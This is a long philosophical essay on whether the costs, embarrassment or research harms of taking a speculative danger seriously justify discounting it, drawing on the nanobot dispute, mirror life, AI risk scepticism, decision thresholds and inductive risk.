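# Do cost, embarrassment and harm to research justify discounting speculative risks?

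## Three reasons experts give for setting a speculative danger aside

Specialists sometimes warn of harms that have never happened, such as a laboratory organism that no immune system can fight, a machine that copies itself without limit, or a particle collider that destroys the planet. Other specialists often decline to take these warnings seriously. Some argue that the harm is impossible or very unlikely. Others, often the same people, argue that taking the warning seriously would waste resources, embarrass experts or their field, or hold back useful research. These arguments recur in disputes over nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

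One example comes from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 1986 K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described "molecular assemblers", devices that would position molecules precisely enough to build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected great benefits from assemblers but warned that self-copying ones threatened life on Earth. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who was campaigning for a national nanotechnology research programme, thought the warning absurd. *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, a page from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reproduces what Smalley wrote for a US government report: "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology."

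Taken alone, that sentence shows nothing about the danger. It expresses a wish for research to continue and gives no reason to think that self-copying machines are impossible.

Smalley gave technical reasons for doubting molecular assemblers in an exchange of letters with Drexler, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He argued that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that getting the right one would take something like an enzyme. The enzymes that chemists know about work in water, he said, and a water-based machine could not make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his designs were factories with computers and conveyors, without enzymes or roaming swarms of nanobots, and that a careful choice of reactants and positions would avoid most unwanted reactions. These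 are all claims about what is physically possible, which chemists can examine.

At the end of his last letter, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and had read 30 of the essays they wrote beforehand. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. Baum adds that Smalley believed talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Frightening children and losing research funding are real harms, but they would be just as large if Drexler were right about the chemistry.

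### What counts as a speculative risk

A speculative risk is a possible harm with no direct precedent, whose probability rests on theory, analogy or judgement rather than on observed frequencies. An insurer can use last year's crashes to estimate how likely drivers are to crash next year, but there are no past cases of runaway nanobots to count. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) expects catastrophic technological risks generally to be novel, rare and hard to study, so that data are scarce and some speculation is unavoidable. "Speculative" here describes the kind of evidence available and leaves open whether the probability is high or low.

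Mirror life is a current example. Most of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and living things overwhelmingly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which no one has made, would use the opposite forms. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* reports that 38 scientists warned against trying to make one in the journal *Science* in December 2024. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says they based their case largely on existing experiments and established biology. Immune systems recognise molecules by shape and often fail to recognise mirror-image ones, so a sufficiently robust mirror bacterium might survive and spread outside the laboratory. The scientists thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

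The scientists who warned about mirror life had strong credentials, and several had earlier hoped to create such organisms themselves. Still, Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* remarks on the "painstakingly speculative language" of their roughly 300-page technical report. Even experts had to speculate, because no such organism exists and they could only infer what one would do from existing experiments.

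Parts of the case for a speculative risk may be well supported even when the overall risk is uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* describes an expert committee's review of research on whether smoke from burning cities would cool the planet. The studies largely agreed that substantial global cooling would follow if enough smoke reached the upper troposphere and the stratosphere, but they disagreed on whether that much smoke would rise so high. With no such war to observe, any estimate of the overall probability depends on how much one trusts the competing models.

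A speculative risk differs from a mere logical possibility, which no theory, analogy or informed judgement gives anyone a reason to expect. It is logically possible, for example, that the next person to whistle in Lisbon will put out the Sun. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, quotes two microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who wrote in June 2026 that if a mirror organism's escape from a laboratory would pose an existential risk, "even the remotest possibility" of an escape must be taken seriously. Read literally, this rule would also require us to take the whistling example seriously, because the imagined harm is large enough. But Imperiale and Casadevall had more than logical possibility to go on. Biologists had described how a mirror organism could cause harm, and the two reported a consensus that its risks far outweighed any benefits.

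### The arguments as premises and conclusion

Let D stand for the danger in question. The argument from wasted resources runs:

- Premise 1: Taking D seriously would use up money, time or attention.
- Premise 2: Those resources would do more good elsewhere.
- Conclusion: Experts should set D aside.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, records the objection that superintelligent machines are hundreds or even thousands of years away, so any effort spent on their dangers now is wasted. Critics of speculative ethics similarly complain that it wastes moral concern, which they regard as a scarce resource.

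The argument from embarrassment replaces the budget with reputation:

- Premise 1: Experts who take D seriously will look foolish, or will make their field look foolish.
- Premise 2: That loss of standing outweighs whatever taking D seriously would achieve.
- Conclusion: Experts should set D aside.

Price notes that warning about speculative dangers can damage a scientist's reputation, because colleagues may disapprove of both doomsaying and unconventional views. Astronomers who warned about asteroid impacts were laughed at. Price met a milder form of the problem in 2012, while helping to plan a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. He told the astronomer Martin Rees, another founder, that some of the subjects they wanted to cover had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and thought this was why the project mattered.

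The argument from harm to research runs:

- Premise 1: Talk of D, or precautions against it, would hold back research through public fear, new rules or lost funding.
- Premise 2: The research is worth more than the protection that the talk or the precautions would bring.
- Conclusion: Experts should set D aside.

Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules, recently urged scientists not to let "concerns and anxieties" about mirror organisms cloud their judgement. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, which quotes him, also reports his hope that a mirror-image ribosome, a version of the cell's protein-building machinery, could greatly speed up drug discovery. A science-blog essay, *Mirror Life*, similarly argues that an outright ban on research would confuse a speculative future with the present.

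People often combine these arguments. One objection Yampolskiy lists is that people should keep quiet about AI risk to protect both the field's funding and its reputation.

Premise 2 in each argument is a comparison. A precaution's value depends partly on how likely D is, so anyone who asserts Premise 2 has already made some estimate of that likelihood, perhaps without noticing. The argument assumes this estimate rather than establishing it.

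### Less likely, or less deserving of effort

Setting a speculative danger aside can mean discounting it in belief, by judging it less likely, or discounting it in priority, by giving it less money, time or attention whatever its probability.

The premises above concern the drawbacks of taking a danger seriously, so they point towards giving it lower priority. To support considering it less likely, they would need a further premise that connects those drawbacks with whether the danger is real. Someone might hold that scientists mostly ridicule claims that deserve it, so embarrassment is a rough sign of error, or that specialists refuse to spend time on a danger because they have already looked at it and found little there. Whether any such premise is true is a separate question, and the answer may differ among the three arguments.

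People can discount a risk in one of these two ways without discounting it in the other. A health official may think a danger is real and still leave it alone because the same money would save more lives if spent on another. Conversely, the applicants in a grant application that Price quotes accepted that many far-fetched possibilities "may turn out to be of negligible concern", but still asked for money to examine them because missing a real danger would do so much harm.

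The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, divides objections to AI risk in nearly the same way. He uses "denial" for the claim that the problem is not real, and "deflection" for the claim that it is real but nobody should work on it, because it cannot be solved, other things matter more, or it is better not to mention it.

People say "not worth worrying about" both of a fault that is too expensive to investigate and of one that does not exist, so they can easily slip from the first meaning to the second. Suppose a driver hears a faint knocking from the engine on the morning of a family holiday. A garage would charge several hundred pounds and keep the car all weekend, so the driver says, "It's not worth worrying about," meaning that a repair would ruin the holiday. Twenty miles later a passenger asks about the noise, and the driver says, "It's nothing," although nobody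 has checked the engine.

In *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, the science writer Philip Ball says that he is "not losing any sleep over grey goo", the popular name for a mass of nanobots that turns everything into sludge. The remark alone gives no reason to dismiss the danger, but Ball goes on to give three. He does not believe Drexler's nanobots would work, and he says that they far exceed current capabilities and that no one is seriously trying to build them. The first reason, if correct, removes the danger altogether. The other two support only the weaker claim that it is less likely soon.

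The mirror-life dispute has the same mixture of arguments. Zhu's point about drug discovery would hold whether or not a mirror bacterium would be dangerous. Ratmir Derda, a chemical biologist and another critic cited by Futurism, says that the human body has already evolved to detect mirror-image sugars. That is evidence about the danger itself, but it doesn't show that the body could defeat an infection.

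People who issue warnings can also confuse doubting a danger with declining to act on it. Yampolskiy describes accepting the science of AI risk but failing to act on it as a form of "denial". He also quotes a definition of the AI risk sceptic that covers doubts about how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and whether spending on safety research is practical. Such labels group a researcher who believes in the danger but would rather fund something else with one who thinks the danger is impossible.

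### Two ways of being wrong

Experts can warn or dismiss, and the danger can be real or not, which gives four outcomes.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts warn** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Experts dismiss** | Wrongful dismissal | Correct dismissal |

A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning about a harm that was not real or would not have come. A false negative, which Price calls a "wrongful dismissal", sets aside a danger that was real. To illustrate the harm this can do, he imagines a maverick who spots an unnoticed pathway to a new pandemic while colleagues laugh.

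Sorting a real case into the table requires judging whether the disaster would have come without precautions. *Mirror Life* relays the argument that worst-case fears about recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists splice together from different sources), genetically modified organisms and synthetic cells repeatedly led to calls for bans, and that the disasters never happened. Some of those warnings may well have been false alarms. But people can also prevent a disaster by heeding a warning and taking effective precautions, so its absence does not settle which cell a case belongs in.

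Here, "wrongful" means mistaken about the world and doesn't imply blame. If a danger had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and then happened, the people who dismissed it may have reasoned well and been unlucky. Discounting in priority can also end in wrongful dismissal, when someone believes in a danger but puts off dealing with it, and it happens before they act.

The nanobot exchange fits the table, but Smalley and Drexler disagreed about which column it belonged in. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, Drexler had raised a false alarm that frightened schoolchildren and perhaps lost the field some public support. If Drexler was right, Smalley had wrongly dismissed a danger. Drexler thought that error would hurt researchers too. In his open letter, which Baum prints, he predicted that false assurances of impossibility would fail to calm the public and would expose Smalley's colleagues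 to a "destructive backlash". Each man accused the other of endangering nanotechnology research, and which accusation was sound depends on their technical dispute about enzymes and conveyors.

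## Whether the cost of taking a danger seriously is evidence about it

Smalley complained about frightened schoolchildren, but he also had arguments from chemistry. People sometimes offer no scientific argument and treat the bad effects of a belief as a reason to think it false. Logicians call this an appeal to consequences.

*And then you are left holding the baby!* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2019) uses an example from the historian Antony Beevor. After the defeat at Stalingrad, a captured German airman told Soviet intelligence officers, "We have got to believe that Germany will win the war," because otherwise there was no use in going on. He gave a strong reason for wanting to believe in victory but no evidence that Germany would win.

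The appeal to consequences is easy to confuse with a perfectly sound kind of argument. Compare these two, where D is again the danger in question:

- If the government announces D, people will panic, so it should not announce D.
- If the government announces D, people will panic, so D is not real.

The first argument is about what to do, and this kind of reasoning is common. Walton's *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* gives the example of a doctor who says that too much salt raises blood pressure, which is bad for you, so you should not eat too much salt. A patient can ask how likely the bad effect is, what the evidence for it is, and whether there are good effects to set against it. Answering those questions cannot fix the second argument, because D could be real even if panic were certain.

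Vague wording can hide the difference, as it did for the driver with the knocking engine. "D should not be regarded as a threat" is ambiguous in the same way. To test whether such wording makes an argument seem more reasonable, van Eemeren and Garssen asked 31 adults with no training in argumentation theory to rate short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Open appeals to consequences averaged 2.10, ambiguously worded ones 3.13, and sound arguments about what to do 5.58. The ambiguous wording made the appeals seem more reasonable, though people still found them fairly unreasonable. The researchers wrote the dialogues and avoided charged subjects, so the effect could be larger or smaller when a respected scientist discusses a danger in their own field.

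### Reasons for believing, saying and doing

Philosophers distinguish practical reasons for a belief, such as wanting it to be true, from epistemic reasons, which bear on whether it is true. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, notes that wishful thinking provides only practical reasons.

Only reasons that bear on whether a claim is true should change its probability. Suppose a biologist thinks D has a 1% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 99. When she learns something new, she should multiply those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new information if D is real divided by its probability if D is not. A laboratory result that is four times as probable if D is real would raise the odds to 4 to 99, or about 3.9%.

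Suppose she learns instead that discussing D in public would cost her laboratory a grant. The funder hates bad publicity and would withdraw the money just as readily whether or not D was real. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her estimate should stay at 1%.

Losing the grant may still be a good reason for her to keep quiet. She could continue to think that D has a 1% chance of being real, say nothing to the newspapers, and stop the experiment that worries her. Colleagues might wrongly take her silence to mean that she sees no danger, but her estimate would not have changed.

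### The action threshold

Practical reasons belong in the decision about what to do. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) illustrates the standard method with someone who wonders whether the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating. She assigns a value to each possible outcome of skating or not skating, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the higher total. If she thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, she should skate.

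The same method gives an action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from dismissing a real danger.

| | The danger is real (probability p) | The danger is not real (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the precaution** | 0 | C |
| **Dismiss the danger** | L | 0 |

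The right choice in each column counts as zero, so C and L measure how much worse the wrong choice is. L is smaller than the full damage from a disaster if the precaution would have prevented only part of that damage or would have been expensive.

Taking the precaution has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, because the cost is wasted only if the danger is not real. Dismissing the danger has an expected loss of p × L. The precaution is the better choice when

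p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and dividing by C + L gives

p > C / (C + L).

If a false alarm would cost 1 unit and a wrongful dismissal 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Now suppose that a false alarm would also embarrass the experts who raise it, and that this embarrassment is as bad as all the other costs of the false alarm combined. C rises to 2, and the threshold to 2/101, or just under 2%.

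An expert who puts p at 1.5% should favour the precaution in the first case and oppose it in the second. If the embarrassment deserves that much weight, it changes what she should recommend, but she should still put p at 1.5%. If she starts telling people that the danger is negligible, she has moved from discounting in priority to discounting in belief.

An expert who puts p at 5% should recommend the precaution in both cases. With L still at 99, dismissal would become the better choice only if C rose above 5.2. Only the ratio of C to L matters, so halving L has the same effect as doubling C. People who think a precaution would do little good therefore have a legitimate reason to give a danger low priority, even if they are sure the danger is real.

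What the expert herself stands to lose can give her a very different threshold from the public's. Suppose she would lose 1 unit of standing for a false alarm and only 3 for a wrongful dismissal, because all her colleagues would have made the same mistake. Her threshold would be 25%, while the public's might still be 1%. She could then have a good selfish reason to ignore a danger that the public should guard against.

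The formula requires a value for p, which is the hardest part to estimate for a speculative risk. Jeffrey notes that the leading statisticians of his day thought no numerical probability could be justified in many cases, but he adds that this does not make the reasonable degree of belief zero. A rough range is sometimes enough. If informed estimates run from 5% to 20% and the threshold is 1%, we can act without settling on a figure. If they run from 0.1% to 3%, the decision depends on where in that range the true value lies, and it may be worth studying the question first.

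The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that doesn't use p. In the example, taking the precaution loses at most 1 and dismissing the danger loses at most 99, so the rule favours the precaution however far-fetched the danger is, even if the precaution is to stop people whistling in Lisbon. Jeffrey thought this was far too pessimistic as a general rule, and that its optimistic opposite, which considers only the best outcome, was no better. He wrote that both presuppose "a great sensitivity on the part of Nature to human likes and dislikes". The appeal to consequences has the same defect. Jeffrey conceded that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had yet explained when.

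### Whether scientists can keep costs out of their conclusions

All this assumes that scientists can estimate p before they consider the costs. Several philosophers have denied this, and their arguments are the most serious challenge to the claim that costs don't affect what we should believe.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner observes that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be, he argues, depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set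 off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered this.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Someone who thinks nanobot warnings do more harm than good might appeal to this idea. If the consequences of a mistake help to decide what scientists should accept, then perhaps wasted money, embarrassment and lost research should make them slower to accept that a danger is real.

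Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and leave others to decide whether to accept them. Suppose a scientist uses tests to estimate the probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate children may need a higher probability than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate pet monkeys. If the scientist only accepts or rejects the batch, at least one of them may get the wrong advice. Reporting the probability lets each of them weigh it against the harm a mistake would do.

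Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who reports that a hypothesis has probability p accepts another hypothesis, that its probability is p. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis than any other, but he admitted that the objection was weighty. He also admitted that his account did not look much like science as people know it, since textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them.

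Jeffrey shows that, in principle, costs need not enter a probability. Keeping them out is harder in practice, because a scientist who advises a minister has to write down some figure or phrase and cannot keep qualifying it indefinitely. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists in this position.

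Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the challenge to the work that scientists do before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven who examined them in 1990, at the request of the paper industry, disagreed so much that they resorted to majority votes.

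A pathologist who calls every borderline case harmless will miss some cancers, which could lead to regulation that is too weak, while calling them all cancerous will overcount cancers and could lead to regulation that is too strict. Pathologists often avoid this kind of bias by examining slides without knowing which animals received the chemical. That could not fully work here, because most of the borderline cases came from the higher doses, which had visibly damaged the livers.

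Douglas finds the same trade-off in the choice of a significance level, the standard a result must meet before scientists treat it as more than chance. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. A larger study could reduce both, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

She finds it again in the interpretation of the results. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, but with only 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a rise of one percentage point. The result is therefore consistent with either a safe dose or a small risk. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries such as the United States, which assumed that some risk remained at any dose.

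If Douglas is right, a regulator who receives a single probability from a toxicologist cannot follow Jeffrey's advice exactly as he intended, because judgements about which errors matter more have already helped to produce that probability. The regulator may then count the same concern twice. If the pathologists called every doubtful growth a cancer because missing one would be terrible, their value of p already reflects some of the concern about L, and a regulator who also applies a low threshold for action adds caution a second time. Double counting can also weaken regulation, when toxicologists who dislike needless regulation pass a low p to an official who shares their dislike. Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, finds value judgements throughout formal risk assessment, says that analysts often make them unknowingly, and recommends acknowledging them openly.

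Still, Douglas limits the role of values in deciding what is true. A scientist may use them to decide which error to risk when the evidence is uncertain, but not as evidence. Their role shrinks as uncertainty does, and almost disappears when a scientist has virtually no chance of being wrong. A pathologist may lean one way on a doubtful slide because of what a mistake would do to public health, but he may not call an obvious tumour harmless because the truth would embarrass his employer. Douglas ends by repeating Hempel's point that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is a bad argument in science as anywhere else.

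### High stakes and knowledge

A related view in philosophy, pragmatic encroachment, holds that practical stakes can affect whether someone knows something. Lloyd gives the example of a host who makes two kinds of sandwich that look nearly identical, one with peanut butter and one without nuts. She remembers putting the nut-free ones on the right in the fridge, and most people would say that she knows which are which. Then she learns that a guest has a severe peanut allergy. Defenders of the view say that she may no longer know that the sandwich on the right is safe, although her memory of where she put them has not changed.

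One argument for their view links knowledge to action. If you know something, you may act as if it is true. The host should not hand that sandwich to her guest without checking, so she does not know that it is nut-free. Evidentialists, who think that what we should believe depends only on evidence, reply that she still knows, and that only what she should do has changed. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, calls the separation of knowledge from practical concerns orthodox, but says that many epistemologists have recently abandoned it to some degree.

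Whichever side is right, the allergy does not make the sandwich on the right any more likely to contain peanuts. The dispute is about how much evidence knowledge requires, so pragmatic encroachment gives no reason to lower p because a belief would have bad consequences.

Pragmatic encroachment might give critics of a warning a different argument. They could say that if a false alarm would be very expensive, nobody knows the danger is real until the evidence is very strong. That may be so, but it doesn't follow that anyone knows the danger isn't real. An expert who assures the public that an experiment is safe is in the host's position, and pragmatic encroachment makes her claim to know this harder to defend as the possible harm grows.

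Defenders of the view also have to explain whose stakes count. The host would be embarrassed to throw away a plate of good sandwiches, but the guest could die if the sandwiches are unsafe.

### The costs of wrongful dismissal

If Rudner and Douglas are right that the consequences of error should affect what scientists accept, those consequences include the harm from wrongly dismissing a danger. To dismiss D as unreal is to accept the hypothesis that there is no danger, and on Rudner's principle that hypothesis needs more support the worse it would be to get it wrong. With C at 1 and L at 99, we should accept it only if it is at least 99% probable, which is equivalent to the 1% action threshold for D. Rudner's question about the atomic bomb has the same form, because the hypothesis that needed strong support was that no runaway reaction would happen.

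People who argue from consequences often list only the ones that suit them. Aristotle, whom Walton quotes, observed that the same thing usually has both good and bad results, so each side in a dispute can find some to cite. For example, one side can argue against education because it attracts envy, and the other can argue for it because it makes us wise.

Counting the costs on both sides won't always favour the warning. Douglas cites an estimate by Carl Cranor that, in the regulation of toxic substances, false negatives cost society more than false positives. But a precaution can also do great harm. Suppose a research ban would prevent a minor laboratory accident but delay an important medicine. C could then be 99 and L only 1, and the ban would be worth having only if the accident were more than 99% likely.

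Either mistake can cause embarrassment. Drexler, for example, predicted a backlash against chemists who gave false assurances. The effects don't necessarily cancel out. If each mistake adds 1 unit of embarrassment, C rises from 1 to 2 and L from 99 to 100, and the threshold is still almost 2%. To bring it back to 1%, wrongful dismissal would have to add 99 units of embarrassment. That might not be absurd for a field that had promised the public there was nothing to fear just before a catastrophe, but someone would have to argue for it.

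### When a cost does carry information

A cost is evidence about a danger when it would probably have been different if the danger were not real. Prices sometimes meet this condition. Suppose an insurer sends engineers to inspect a laboratory, then quotes ten times the usual premium. If the insurer does this to 60% of laboratories with a serious fault and 20% of those without one, the likelihood ratio is 3. A manager who thought there was a 1% chance of a serious fault should now put it at about 3%.

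The quotation is informative because the people who set it had looked at the building and tend to charge more when something is wrong. Her reluctance to pay the premium is no reason to change her estimate. If the insurer had raised premiums for every laboratory in the country after losing money on hurricanes, she would be just as reluctant to pay, but she should leave her estimate at 1%.

Jeffrey makes a similar point about betting. If the longest odds someone will give on the ice holding are 4 to 1, those odds are a fair sign of their confidence. He compares the odds to the mercury in a thermometer, which indicates temperature reliably only within a certain range. A person of moderate means might happily bet $1 at odds they would refuse for $1,000, though their confidence in the ice is the same.

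The largest catastrophes lie well outside that range. Nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end. If a disaster would bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has little reason to charge more to cover one ten times as large. Cheap insurance against such an event would therefore be weak evidence that it is unlikely.

Even an informative price adds little once the reasons behind it are known. If the manager learns from the engineers' report that they found a cracked ventilation duct, she should base her estimate of the risk on the duct. If she raised it once for the duct and again for the premium, she would be counting the same evidence twice. Similarly, even if ridicule from scientists is a rough sign of error, it would be better to find out their reasons.

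Belief in a danger can also change its probability. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail, so a regulator estimating the chance of a collapse has to consider the effect of a public warning. Fear of Drexler's assemblers, by contrast, does not affect whether a machine can position molecules precisely.

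## The argument from wasted money and attention

A chemist can work out whether Drexler's assemblers are possible, but someone still has to decide how much money and attention their risks deserve. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) criticized ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology for debating immortality, mind-reading machines and redesigned human bodies while neglecting technologies that already existed. He faulted enthusiasts and opponents alike, because both lent credibility to futures he found unbelievable.

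### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann has no objection to saying that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he thinks people slide from this to the very different claim that anyone who now doubts whether research can make us immortal is complicit in murder. He calls dropping the "if" in this way "foreshortening the conditional".

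The same slide in an argument about privacy looks like this:

- Premise: If machines could read our thoughts, we would need new privacy laws.
- Conclusion: We need new privacy laws.

The conclusion follows only with a second premise, that machines can read our thoughts or soon will be able to. Nordmann found the same gap in calls to reorganise the economy for the abundance that molecular manufacturing would bring, and in calls to change criminal law so that courts could hold machines responsible.

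He also collected examples of how readers overlook the missing premise. A newspaper article said a future of routine brain implants within 30 years was "anything but" far-fetched, because other people were discussing even wilder scenarios. The draft minutes of a workshop noted that paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, about five letters, up from 2 bits a few years earlier. The minutes added that, at a similar rate of progress, such patients might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that picking letters on a screen by concentrating is not a slow version of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend in thought-reading to extend.

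In these cases, Nordmann says, writers present a remote possibility as foresight. He also criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that assuming artificial intelligence to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann interprets this as saying that we should take seriously anything we cannot rule out. He compares that reasoning to creationists' demand for equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

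Nordmann is right that "we can't rule it out" doesn't indicate how likely something is. But Bostrom made a slightly stronger claim. He said that the assumption of no human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 "could well turn out to be false", which implies a substantial probability. Nordmann could fairly ask for the evidence, though this is a different kind of claim from the one about the whistler in Lisbon.

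Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades" is also a conditional. People responded by asking whether the trend was real and what could stop it, and ethicists did not start working on the moral problems of underwater life. He wants people to treat speculative technologies the same way, by examining the "if" first.

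Nordmann is less hostile to studying far-fetched possibilities than his title suggests. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting near Edinburgh where he spoke, lists his recommendations. One was a report by a scientific academy on whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. Another was a committee of historians and statisticians to examine the claim that all technology improves exponentially. Nordmann was willing to spend money and expert time on finding out whether a technology was feasible, but not on working out how to live with it before that was known.

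### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

An ethicist who always treats speculative technologies as hypothetical could still be using her time badly. Nordmann calls ethical concern "a scarce resource" and says that we must not squander it on incredible futures. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts from the brain, doctors were already using electrodes to change what the brain did. This treatment, deep-brain stimulation, could relieve tremors or severe depression as soon as it was switched on. It could also alter a patient's mood, which raises questions about who should control it.

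In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) develop this into an argument about opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the same resources could have done. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology lagged behind the science. Six years later, the field had a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought that too much of this work was futuristic and that ethics had therefore run ahead of the science.

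Nordmann and Rip were answering the editors of a book on nanoethics, who had written that even if advanced nanotechnology was a remote possibility, its scenarios were disruptive enough to "merit consideration". The editors suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. This compares C with L from the action threshold. Nordmann and Rip reply that the comparison leaves out the other ethical questions that people could have worked on.

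Nordmann and Rip take one of their examples from medicine. Ethicists had worried that nanotechnology would diagnose diseases that nobody could treat. Nordmann and Rip point out that a sensor that collects more data does not improve diagnosis until someone knows how the data relate to a disease, and that researchers often struggle to establish this. Meanwhile, few nanoethicists had written about devices that monitor patients from a distance, which were likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

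The example suggests that some present issues were neglected, but it doesn't show that speculation was the cause. A philosopher who gives up writing about mind-reading machines might turn to remote monitoring or to an unrelated topic such as free will. Nordmann and Rip also say little about how much good another paper on remote monitoring would do. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* makes the more cautious claim that unrealistic scenarios in applied ethics can be harmful if they divert attention from more urgent issues, but whether they do so also needs checking.

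### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in the same journal in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided everything too speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their work might lead, and some of our most important ethical projects would be excluded. Cities draw up evacuation plans for floods that may never come, and it would be odd to tell the planners to wait until flooding began.

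Her main claim is that the focus on speculation is a distraction. She thinks we should judge work on a problem by whether it promotes what is most valuable, since even a problem that is certain to arise can be trivial. She notes that, under cost-benefit analysis, we should prepare for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. She uses this against the philosophers John Weckert and James Moor, who wanted to take precautions only against "credible" threats. Their version of the precautionary principle would ignore some dangers that cost-benefit analysis would count, even though people usually think of the principle as the more cautious approach.

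Roache also doubts that we are good at judging which scenarios are likely. Psychologists have found that people's estimates depend partly on whether they would welcome the outcome, whether the activity behind it is voluntary, and whether it seems familiar and controllable. An ethicist who ignored scenarios that seemed improbable to her would let those biases influence what she studies.

Nordmann also objected that we cannot coherently imagine ourselves as beings without our present limits, so questions about such beings make no sense. Roache doubts that this problem exists. Even if it does, it concerns human enhancement and has little to do with most speculative risks. We understand, for example, what it would mean for a mirror bacterium to kill people.

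Nordmann's criticism of the slide from "if" to "then" still holds despite this reply, because the slide is a mistake in logic. But an ethicist can avoid it by making the uncertainty explicit. She can say that there is a 1% chance of mind-reading machines within 30 years, and that even this chance justifies a month's work on privacy law. Nordmann's complaint about false foresight also holds. It is a good reason to correct an exaggerated probability, but the subject may still deserve a month's work after the correction. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* recommends a version of this approach, in which speculation rests on solid scientific knowledge and is openly labeled as speculation.

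The premise about scarcity is true of any one person's working week. It implies that ethicists should rank the problems they might work on, but not that speculative ones should rank last. To show that, Nordmann would need to compare the value of different projects, and pointing to a few neglected topics is not enough. Roache's argument is stronger in principle, but her advice to maximise what is valuable is hard to follow when nobody knows how likely a danger is. Whether a particular speculative project is a waste therefore depends on estimates.

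### What a study is worth

When people first raise a speculative danger, the proposed spending is often on a study. A study may be worth paying for even when p is below the action threshold, because it usually costs much less than the precaution. The value of information is how much it is worth to learn something before deciding.

Let r be the chance, if the danger is real, that the study lets us avert the loss L. A simple test is that the study is worth funding if

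cost < p × r × L.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a danger is real, and that it would cause a loss of $1 trillion. Suppose also that a study would have a 1 in 2 chance of recognising the danger if it is real, that governments would then have a 2 in 5 chance of acting, and that their action would have a 1 in 2 chance of working. Multiplying these three chances gives an r of 1/10. The study is worth up to

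1/1,000 × 1/10 × $1 trillion = $100 million.

The test can also run backwards. A $10 million study breaks even when

p = $10 million / (1/10 × $1 trillion) = 1/10,000.

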